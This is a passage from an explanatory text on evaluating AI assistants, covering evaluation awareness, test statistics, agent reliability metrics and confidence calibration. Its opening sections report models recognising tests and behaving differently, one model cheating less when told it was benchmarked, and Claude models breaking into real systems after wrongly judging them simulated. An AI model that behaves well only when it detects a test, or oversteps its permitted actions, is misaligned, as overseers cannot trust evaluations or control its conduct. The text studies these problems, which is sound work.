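A test is also poor evidence if the system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The refund function can't do this, because it receives only two dates, and a tester who enters 1 March and 31 March gives it the same input as a customer with those dates. A conventional program may still fail in use because the servers are busier than they were during testing, but it can't detect a test unless someone has written code for that purpose.

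Volkswagen shipped cars with such a branch. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Independent road tests had already raised suspicions. Somebody had to write code for this behavior, and Contag, Li and colleagues later found that code and described it in *How They Did It* (2017).

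A language model can behave differently in a test without any code written to detect tests. It computes its response from the whole message, including details that make a test look artificial, such as a customer called Jane Doe with order number 12345. Training can unintentionally link these details to different behaviour, and an inspector can't find the link by reading the weights.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by having GPT-5.2 label complete records as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, relying mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% for real conversations, which is another argument for building tests from real use.

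Replaying an agent's work is harder because the shop can't let an untested assistant pay real refunds. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, guided by the original conversation and records of earlier responses. They then had a third model pick the real run from pairs of real and imitated ones. At first it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. With every improvement in place, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

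AI models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported more broadly, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make it possible to catch an AI system misbehaving are weakening. The research behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

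### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model recognises a test but would have behaved the same way anyway, the recognition does no harm. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with access to the model's internal workings judged that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that these figures leave out what matters most, because Anthropic gave almost no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

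In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning or a restriction. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions, so some of the gap may come from models guessing wrongly what a test is about.

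*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a newer model, using a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, though it appears to contradict it, because the added line reveals part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. It comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

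### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Models can also treat real use as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

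Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the earlier steps, those copies were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Researchers also reran the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, but the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

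Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal behaviour this severe. None included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted limits. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30%, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the improvement means for real systems, and it says that designing tests representative of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

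In a similar incident during UK AISI's own testing, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. An improvement from training would probably carry over to real use, but one that depends on noticing a test would not.

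## How many test runs it takes to measure a failure rate

Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 200 refund requests drawn at random from real messages, and the assistant decides 184 of them correctly. That is a success rate of 92%, but another 200 requests would probably give a slightly different figure. The shop needs to know how far the true rate could be from 92%.

### Putting an interval around 92%

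The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true one. For a success rate p on n independent cases, it is

```
standard error = sqrt( p × (1 − p) / n )
               = sqrt( 0.92 × 0.08 / 200 ) = 0.019, or 1.9 points
```

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises evaluators to report the standard error with every score. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 92%, from 88.2% to 95.8%. If the shop repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated should contain the true rate.

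This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests of language models are too small for this. If an assistant gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if nobody could doubt that it was perfect. In their simulations with 100 cases, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

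```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                            = 91.2%
margin = z × sqrt( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)        = 3.8 points
```

The shop's interval therefore runs from 87.4% to 95.0%. Both ends are within a percentage point of those from the simpler method, so the choice of method makes little difference at 200 cases. It matters much more for a perfect score on 20 cases, where the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

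The shop also has to decide which failure rate it wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same 200 messages many times would measure the first almost exactly, but the second would remain uncertain because a different sample of messages could give a different result. Two assistants can therefore differ clearly on the test even when the evidence is inconclusive about whether they would differ with future customers.

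### Detecting a small regression

Now suppose that a new version of the assistant is right only 89% of the time. On 200 messages, that means about six more failures, which could easily be chance. To plan a comparison, the shop chooses how often it will accept a false alarm, usually 5%, and how often it wants to catch a real drop of this size, usually 80%. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of cases per version is

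```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.03²  ≈ 1,500
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large would take nearly four times as many cases.

The shop can save a lot of work by giving both versions the same messages. Suppose the new version gets 5% of messages wrong that the old one got right, and gets 2% right that the old one got wrong. The versions have the same result on the other 93%, so differences in difficulty between those messages no longer add noise:

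```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) / 0.03²  ≈ 600
```

Repeating each question can reduce the variation that comes from random sampling of tokens, which pairing can't remove. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But if the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, repetition can reduce the variance of a single model's score by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

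Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise unless customers will get the lower temperature too. On a true-or-false test where a model's chance of being right varies evenly from one-third to 100% between questions, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, which is right on three-quarters of the questions, so its score rises to 75%.

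Related cases cause the opposite problem, making a test look more precise than it is. Suppose the shop makes 1,500 test messages by taking 300 real ones and writing four variations of each. An assistant that misunderstands one message will often misunderstand its variations. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 messages are worth only about 500 independent ones:

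```
effective cases = 1,500 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 500
```

Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was about three times as large after accounting for the shared passages, so the test had roughly the precision of 1,000 independent questions. The usual correction for grouped questions also becomes unreliable when there are few cases. Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes.

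### Stopping a test early

A badly broken version should be detectable without running hundreds of test cases. Testers can check the result after every batch and stop once the difference looks significant, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, about 19% of comparisons between equally good versions would show a significant difference at some point. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on more efficient evaluation, warns that many methods for choosing test cases efficiently have this weakness.

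Anytime-valid tests allow repeated checking, and one kind works like a series of bets. The shop starts with £1 and bets against the claim that its assistant is right at least 92% of the time. Each failure multiplies its money by 2.5 (0.20/0.08), and each success multiplies it by 0.87 (0.80/0.92). If the claim is true, these bets can't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, however often the shop checks. If the assistant is right only 80% of the time, the shop will reach £20 after about 50 cases on average.

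Those odds work well for detecting a large drop in accuracy. If the assistant were right 89% of the time, the same bets would usually lose money, so the shop would need different odds and several hundred cases to detect the drop.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes stopping a test once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough, for example four percentage points wide. The interval depends only on the results and the evaluator's prior beliefs, so the reason for stopping doesn't affect it. But the test cases have to come in random order, and the method can fail if the model changes during the test.

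### From a rate to a release decision

Some teams compare their measured rates with fixed release thresholds. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing assistant. New builds had to complete at least 80% of test tasks, pass at least 95% of safety tests and cite evidence in at least 80% of the answers that needed it. They also had to meet thresholds for speed and for keeping track of a conversation. Engineers reviewed builds that narrowly missed a threshold, and the gate rejected any build that scored below 70% of one. Over 38 runs, it rejected two builds that it would have let through without the evidence requirement.

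The test set grew from 59 to 133 cases during the study, which is small for a fixed threshold of 80%. A build with a true completion rate of 75% would score 80% or more about 16% of the time with 59 cases, and 9% of the time with 133. This risk was tolerable because ordinary builds scored 92% to 95% in early trials, well above the threshold.

The refund shop wants the right decision on at least 99% of ordinary requests, which leaves much less room for error. It could require 299 correct decisions in a row, since an assistant that is right 99% of the time has just under a 5% chance of managing that. This protects customers, but it would often reject good assistants, as one that is right 99.5% of the time would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing up to two failures in 628 cases protects customers equally well and raises that pass rate to 39%, and larger tests would raise it further.

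### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an assistant fails on the same requests each time. Two measures help with this. If an assistant attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k, the general form of pass^5, is the probability that all of them do. For a task with success rate p and independent attempts,

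```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

Evaluators then average the result over all tasks. Two systems with the same average can have very different scores:

| System | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The right measure depends on how the system is used. A coding agent can make eight attempts and use a test suite to find one that works, so pass@8 is a fair measure of its value. pass^k is more relevant to a shop, which can't send a customer eight decisions to see which is right, and which wants to treat customers with identical cases the same way.

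Still, the system with the higher pass^8 isn't always better. A customer who writes once has a 10% chance of a wrong answer from either. A majority vote among five attempts would be right about 99% of the time with the first system, but voting wouldn't help the second, which fails the same tasks every time. The second system's advantage is that testers can find those tasks and send them to staff.

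Real models show both patterns. Keller and colleagues use a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their results varied more from one question to another.

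When runs are few, raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, squaring 80% gives a pass^2 of 64%. But only six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the unbiased estimate is 60%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure whether agents have become more reliable as well as more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 tasks that involve searching the web and handling files, and τ-bench supplied the 26 airline tasks that remained after the audit of its answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

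The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. From the results they calculated twelve metrics, grouped under four headings:

| Dimension | Metrics | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, use them in the same order, and cost about the same | Outcomes varied noticeably for all models. Agents chose similar actions but in different orders. |
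| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail, formats change or users reword a request | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely. |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches accuracy, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matched accuracy better in newer models. On GAIA, it became no better at separating successes from failures. |
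| Safety | How often agents break stated rules, and how serious the violations are | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because good scores on the other dimensions could hide a rare disaster. Larger models did better on most dimensions, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

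To measure outcome consistency, the researchers took the share of successful runs, p, for each task and calculated (2p − 1)². This gives 1 if all five runs have the same outcome and falls towards 0 as the results approach an even split. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a true value of 0.64. With only five runs, chance agreement inflates the result, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The measure can still rank models, but the gap between a poor score and a good one is smaller than it would be with more runs.

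The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample. At a success rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error for similar tasks would be about 15 percentage points either way, and repeating the same tasks would only partly reduce it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used just two benchmarks, one set of supporting software for each, and a grader to judge safety. They chose the metrics and weights, and running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they are in use. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and stronger ones have since appeared.

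### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy, since one agent may fail on a known set of tasks while another with equal accuracy fails unpredictably. They respond to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that this holds for a perfect agent, which is always right and therefore consistent, and can truthfully claim complete confidence, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect.

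The objection is partly right, because a higher average success rate leaves less room for inconsistency. With an average of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and the two systems in the earlier table are at those extremes. With an average of 99.9%, it can only be between 99.2% and 99.9%, so a team whose agent succeeds that often would learn little from pass^8.

The argument doesn't cover how severe the remaining failures are, which accuracy doesn't measure. It also assumes that customers word their requests much like those in the benchmark.

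### How errors build up over long tasks

Small failure rates matter when a task has many steps. If every step has to succeed and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, a task with 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time and one with 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR expresses a task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. The chance of success then halves with every additional time horizon,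 as with radioactive decay:

```
chance of success = 0.5 ^ (task length / 50% time horizon)
```

On this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 25% chance on a two-hour task. High reliability is possible only on very short tasks:

| Required success rate | Longest task for an agent with a one-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |
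| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

Today's agents have much longer horizons, but the proportions would be the same. Ord thought the pattern might arise because long tasks consist of many subtasks, and agents at the time were poor at recovering from a mistake in any one of them.

METR's results suggested that agents did worse on short tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the model implies they would be about three times shorter. METR had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, so the bottom rows of the table are extrapolated.

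In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and accepted a new analysis in which the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. That analysis used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and less than 1 for a falling one. The leading models had shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9.

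However, a falling curve can arise even if the risk stays constant within each task. Suppose agents fail at a constant rate of 1% a minute on half of all tasks and 10% a minute on the other half. They would succeed on 64% of 10-minute tasks and 28% of one-hour tasks, with nearly all the one-hour successes coming from the easier half. Someone who assumed a single constant rate from the 10-minute result would expect only 7% at one hour, and might wrongly conclude that agents become safer as a task goes on.

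Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves like METR's can't show whether the hazard within each task is constant or falls, however precisely they are measured, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once, so the share of one-hour tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls, that share should be lower than the two-hour success rate.

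In METR's data, Zhao found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. Zhao had to assume that runs are independent, that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. Given these results, the constant-hazard model may be closer to the truth than Ord's withdrawal suggests, but the question remains open.

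Experiments that directly vary the length of a task have also given mixed results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared possible curves across 10,664 runs. Geometric decay, which a constant hazard produces, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, the model stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues from 23,392 runs of ten models that success falls faster than geometric decay. One model succeeded on 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long, where geometric decay would give 33%. Yet the average for all ten models fell only from 76% to 51% at that length, far above the 34% that geometric decay would give. Averaging strong models with weak ones probably explains some of the gap, since the strong ones hardly declined.

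Geometric decay gives the shop a reasonable first guess at the success rate of a longer workflow, but the shop still needs to test the whole workflow. The actual rate can be higher if the agent checks its work, or lower if an early mistake leads to errors in every later step.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are unacceptable even at rates far below 1%. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 refunds and none goes to the wrong card. The true rate could still be above zero, and the shop can work out how far above by asking which rate would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

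```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3 / n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 clean tests, the shop can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3 refunds in 1,000 go to the wrong card. If it pays 50,000 refunds a year, as many as 150 could still be misdirected. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

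The rule needs a count of all the cases, including those without failures. In their review of reliability engineering for AI, Pan and colleagues observe that published accounts of AI incidents rarely record how many tasks the system performed or how many hours it was used. Without such a figure, nobody can convert the number of incidents into a rate.

Aviation has some of the strictest targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's goal of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure:

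```
3,000,000,000 hours / 8,766 hours in a year  ≈ 342,000 years
```

Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years. If a failure occurred and engineers fixed the cause, the earlier hours would be only indirect evidence about the new version.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA argued that testing can't establish the reliability expected of conventional life-critical software within any practical time. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year using Bayesian statistics. If a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, and engineers have no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another thousand without failing.

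The limit also applies to deterministic programs, because their systematic faults, like the day-30 bug, look random until somebody finds the trigger. A flight-control program may fail every time a certain combination of speed, altitude and sensor readings occurs, but nobody knows which combination or when it will occur. Reading the code can rule out such faults in a program as short as the refund function, but large programs are much harder to read, so their engineers need other evidence too.

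### What driving records can establish

Self-driving cars are a useful example because the crash rate of human drivers is already known. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A test with 80% power to show that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would require about 11 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 500 years to drive that far.

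Fleets have grown faster than that example assumed. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and they have probably passed 275 million since. At the average death rate for human drivers, the expected number of deaths in 127 million miles is 1.4, so even zero deaths over that distance couldn't show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

Less severe crashes are far more common, so they provide evidence sooner. In the same record, Waymo reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the areas where its cars operate. Although the company made the comparison itself, this is good evidence that the cars are safer in those places. It is only indirect evidence about deaths, which may have different causes. The total also combines many versions of the software, and someone has to decide whether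 to count crashes in which a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers can reach a strong conclusion from a short test if they already have good reason to trust the system. Suppose that proofs, inspections and the record of a similar product make them 90% confident that a controller fails at most once in a billion hours. They put the remaining 10% on a fault that would cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average. They then run 100 copies for three weeks, or about 50,000 hours in total, and nothing fails. A controller with that fault would have had only a 0.7% chance of surviving the test:

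```
confidence after the test = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.007) = 99.9%
```

The result depends heavily on how often the suspected fault would cause a failure. If it would do so only once in ten million hours, which is still 100 times the target rate, a faulty controller would survive the same test 99.5% of the time. The engineers would still be 90% confident after the test, as they were before it. Testing can rule out frequent failures, but confidence about very rare ones has to come from other sources. Accelerated testing, which puts a system under unusual stress to bring failures on sooner, helps only if engineers know how failures under stress relate to those in normal use.

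Learned systems are at a disadvantage here. An engineer can prove that a short piece of flight code never divides by zero, and the proof holds until somebody changes the code or its assumptions. Nobody can rule out a payment to the wrong card by reading a language model's weights. Even if the shop went a year without such a payment under the previous model, that record gives it much less reason for confidence in the provider's new model, which may handle the same request differently.

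## Estimating when an individual answer is likely to be wrong

The shop may know that its assistant gets 3% of refund decisions wrong but not know which ones to check. Flagging doubtful decisions would let staff review only those.

Conventional programs often give such a warning without anyone planning it. If an order has no purchase date, the refund function can't do the subtraction, so it stops with an error message that identifies the line. Some mistakes pass silently, as the mistyped `<` does on day 30, but missing data or a broken connection will usually stop a program or produce an error code. A language model that receives a message with no purchase date may write "Your refund has been approved" in the same friendly style it uses for a valid request.

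Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often a model's wording signals that its answer is wrong. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, first in full and then with a key detail removed, such as by replacing "Geronimo" with "this chief" in a question about his tribe. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They got 52.0% of the rest wrong, compared with 39.1% of the complete questions. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

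### What a warning has to do

A useful warning appears mostly on wrong answers and early enough for someone to stop the payment. If the warning is a number, such as 80% confidence, the shop also needs to know how often decisions with that number are right.

It also helps to know why an answer is doubtful. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it, and aleatoric if it lies in the situation itself. The assistant's answer about the November boots may be doubtful because it wasn't given the shop's rule for gifts, and supplying the rule would settle the matter. But suppose a customer writes only "it's stopped working", and half the customers who write this received a faulty item while the other half dropped it. A thousand more examples would only confirm that the chances are even, so the assistant needs to ask the customer what happened or pass the case to staff. A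 confidence of 50% could describe either case, so the number alone isn't enough to decide what to do next.

Some epistemic uncertainty is hard to train away because the facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday.

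### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the assistant decides ten requests and gets seven right. (A real measurement would need far more cases.) Three different methods each give a confidence score to the same ten decisions:

| Requests | Decision | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Right | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Two | Right | 70% | 50% | 99% |
| Three | Wrong | 70% | 50% | 95% |

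Three common measures compare a system's confidence in its decisions with whether they were right. To measure calibration error, the tester groups cases with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, scored 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Discrimination, usually reported as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

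```
calibration error = sum over groups of
                    (group size / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|
Brier score       = average of (confidence − outcome)²
AUROC             = (pairs ranked correctly + half of tied pairs) / all right-wrong pairs
```

Under method B, all five decisions at 90% were right, as were two of the five at 50%, so each group is off by 10 points and the calibration error is 0.10. The Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.13. There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong decision, of which 15 are in the correct order and 6 are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86.

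| Measure | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| AUROC (1 is best, 0.5 is chance) | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1 |

Method A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every decision the same score, so it can't help the shop choose which decisions to check. Method C is badly overconfident, yet a cutoff at 97% would separate every right decision from every wrong one. With enough labelled cases, the shop could correct method C by replacing each score with the accuracy observed at that score. A similar correction wouldn't help with method A, because every decision would still have the same score. Better calibration, which Rabanser and colleagues found in newer agents, is therefore not enough by itself to identify the decisions most likely to be wrong.

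### Where a confidence score can come from

The method that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model computes for each token. *The First Token Knows* tested scores taken from the first token of an answer on factual questions, using three models with seven or eight billion weights. The AUROC averaged 0.875 on one set of questions and 0.764 on another. Comparing the meanings of ten further answers did slightly worse, at 0.839 and 0.748, and took much more computation. But some services don't return token probabilities, and in a long answer these probabilities also reflect the choice of wording. For example, a model may give similar probabilities to "sorry" and "unfortunately" even when it is certain to refuse.

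Training can also distort these probabilities. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared training stages in four families of open models. Preference optimization, a stage that trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other, raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 points but barely changed accuracy or discrimination. Rescaling the probabilities removed most of the difference between stages. These models were therefore more like method C than method A.

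The shop can also ask the model how confident it is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on ten models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 51% to 94%, and their calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. Stated numbers tend to cluster on a few values, such as 90 and 95. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) got a finer-grained score from the probabilities the model gave to the digits it could have written, but this raised AUROC by only 0.9 points.

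Repeated answers give another signal, because a model that is guessing often guesses differently each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement with stated confidence for three reasoning models on 17 tasks. They also combined the two by averaging them. The table gives the AUROC for each method:

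| Subject | Stated, 1 answer | Stated, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers | Combined, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two answers beat either signal alone from eight answers, so a team on a budget should probably combine signals before paying for more answers. Results were weakest in law, perhaps the subject closest to applying a refund policy. Stated confidence from one answer scored 0.574 there, and the combined score from eight answers only 0.681. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement also doesn't reveal an error when a model repeats the same wrong answer.

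Finally, a developer with access to a model's internal values can train a small program to predict errors from them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that many of the impressive published results for such detectors depend on flawed tests. Four of the six test collections they studied put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these, a program with no access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.98 just by comparing the wording of the texts.

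The other two collections used answers that models had written freely. On one, the best two trained detectors scored about 0.91. On the other, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to chance. An assistant that answers from the shop's returns page does a similar task, so a detector's good score on other collections is weak evidence that it would work for the shop.

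Studies disagree about which source is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the measurement method even when the answers are the same, so the shop has to compare the sources on its own labelled messages.

### Recognising unfamiliar requests

Confidence scores are often least reliable on inputs unlike those used to develop them. In one comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a calibration error of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced the errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points.

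One remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs separately. A program can convert each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and measure how far a new message is from the nearest one in the test set. The shop might then send staff any message that is farther away than 99% of past messages were. This would probably catch a letter in Welsh or a complaint about a product the shop has never sold. It could miss the message about the November boots, which looks much like hundreds of ordinary ones, and it would also flag some odd messages that the assistant handles well.

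Models vary widely in how often they recognise unfamiliar subjects without such a check. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test that asked 57 models to classify invented species of microbe and let them answer "NA" if they didn't know a species. The share of answers that treated an invented species as real ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

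### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the shop chooses 90%, and staff label each of 100 randomly selected messages "refund", "refuse" or "pass to staff".

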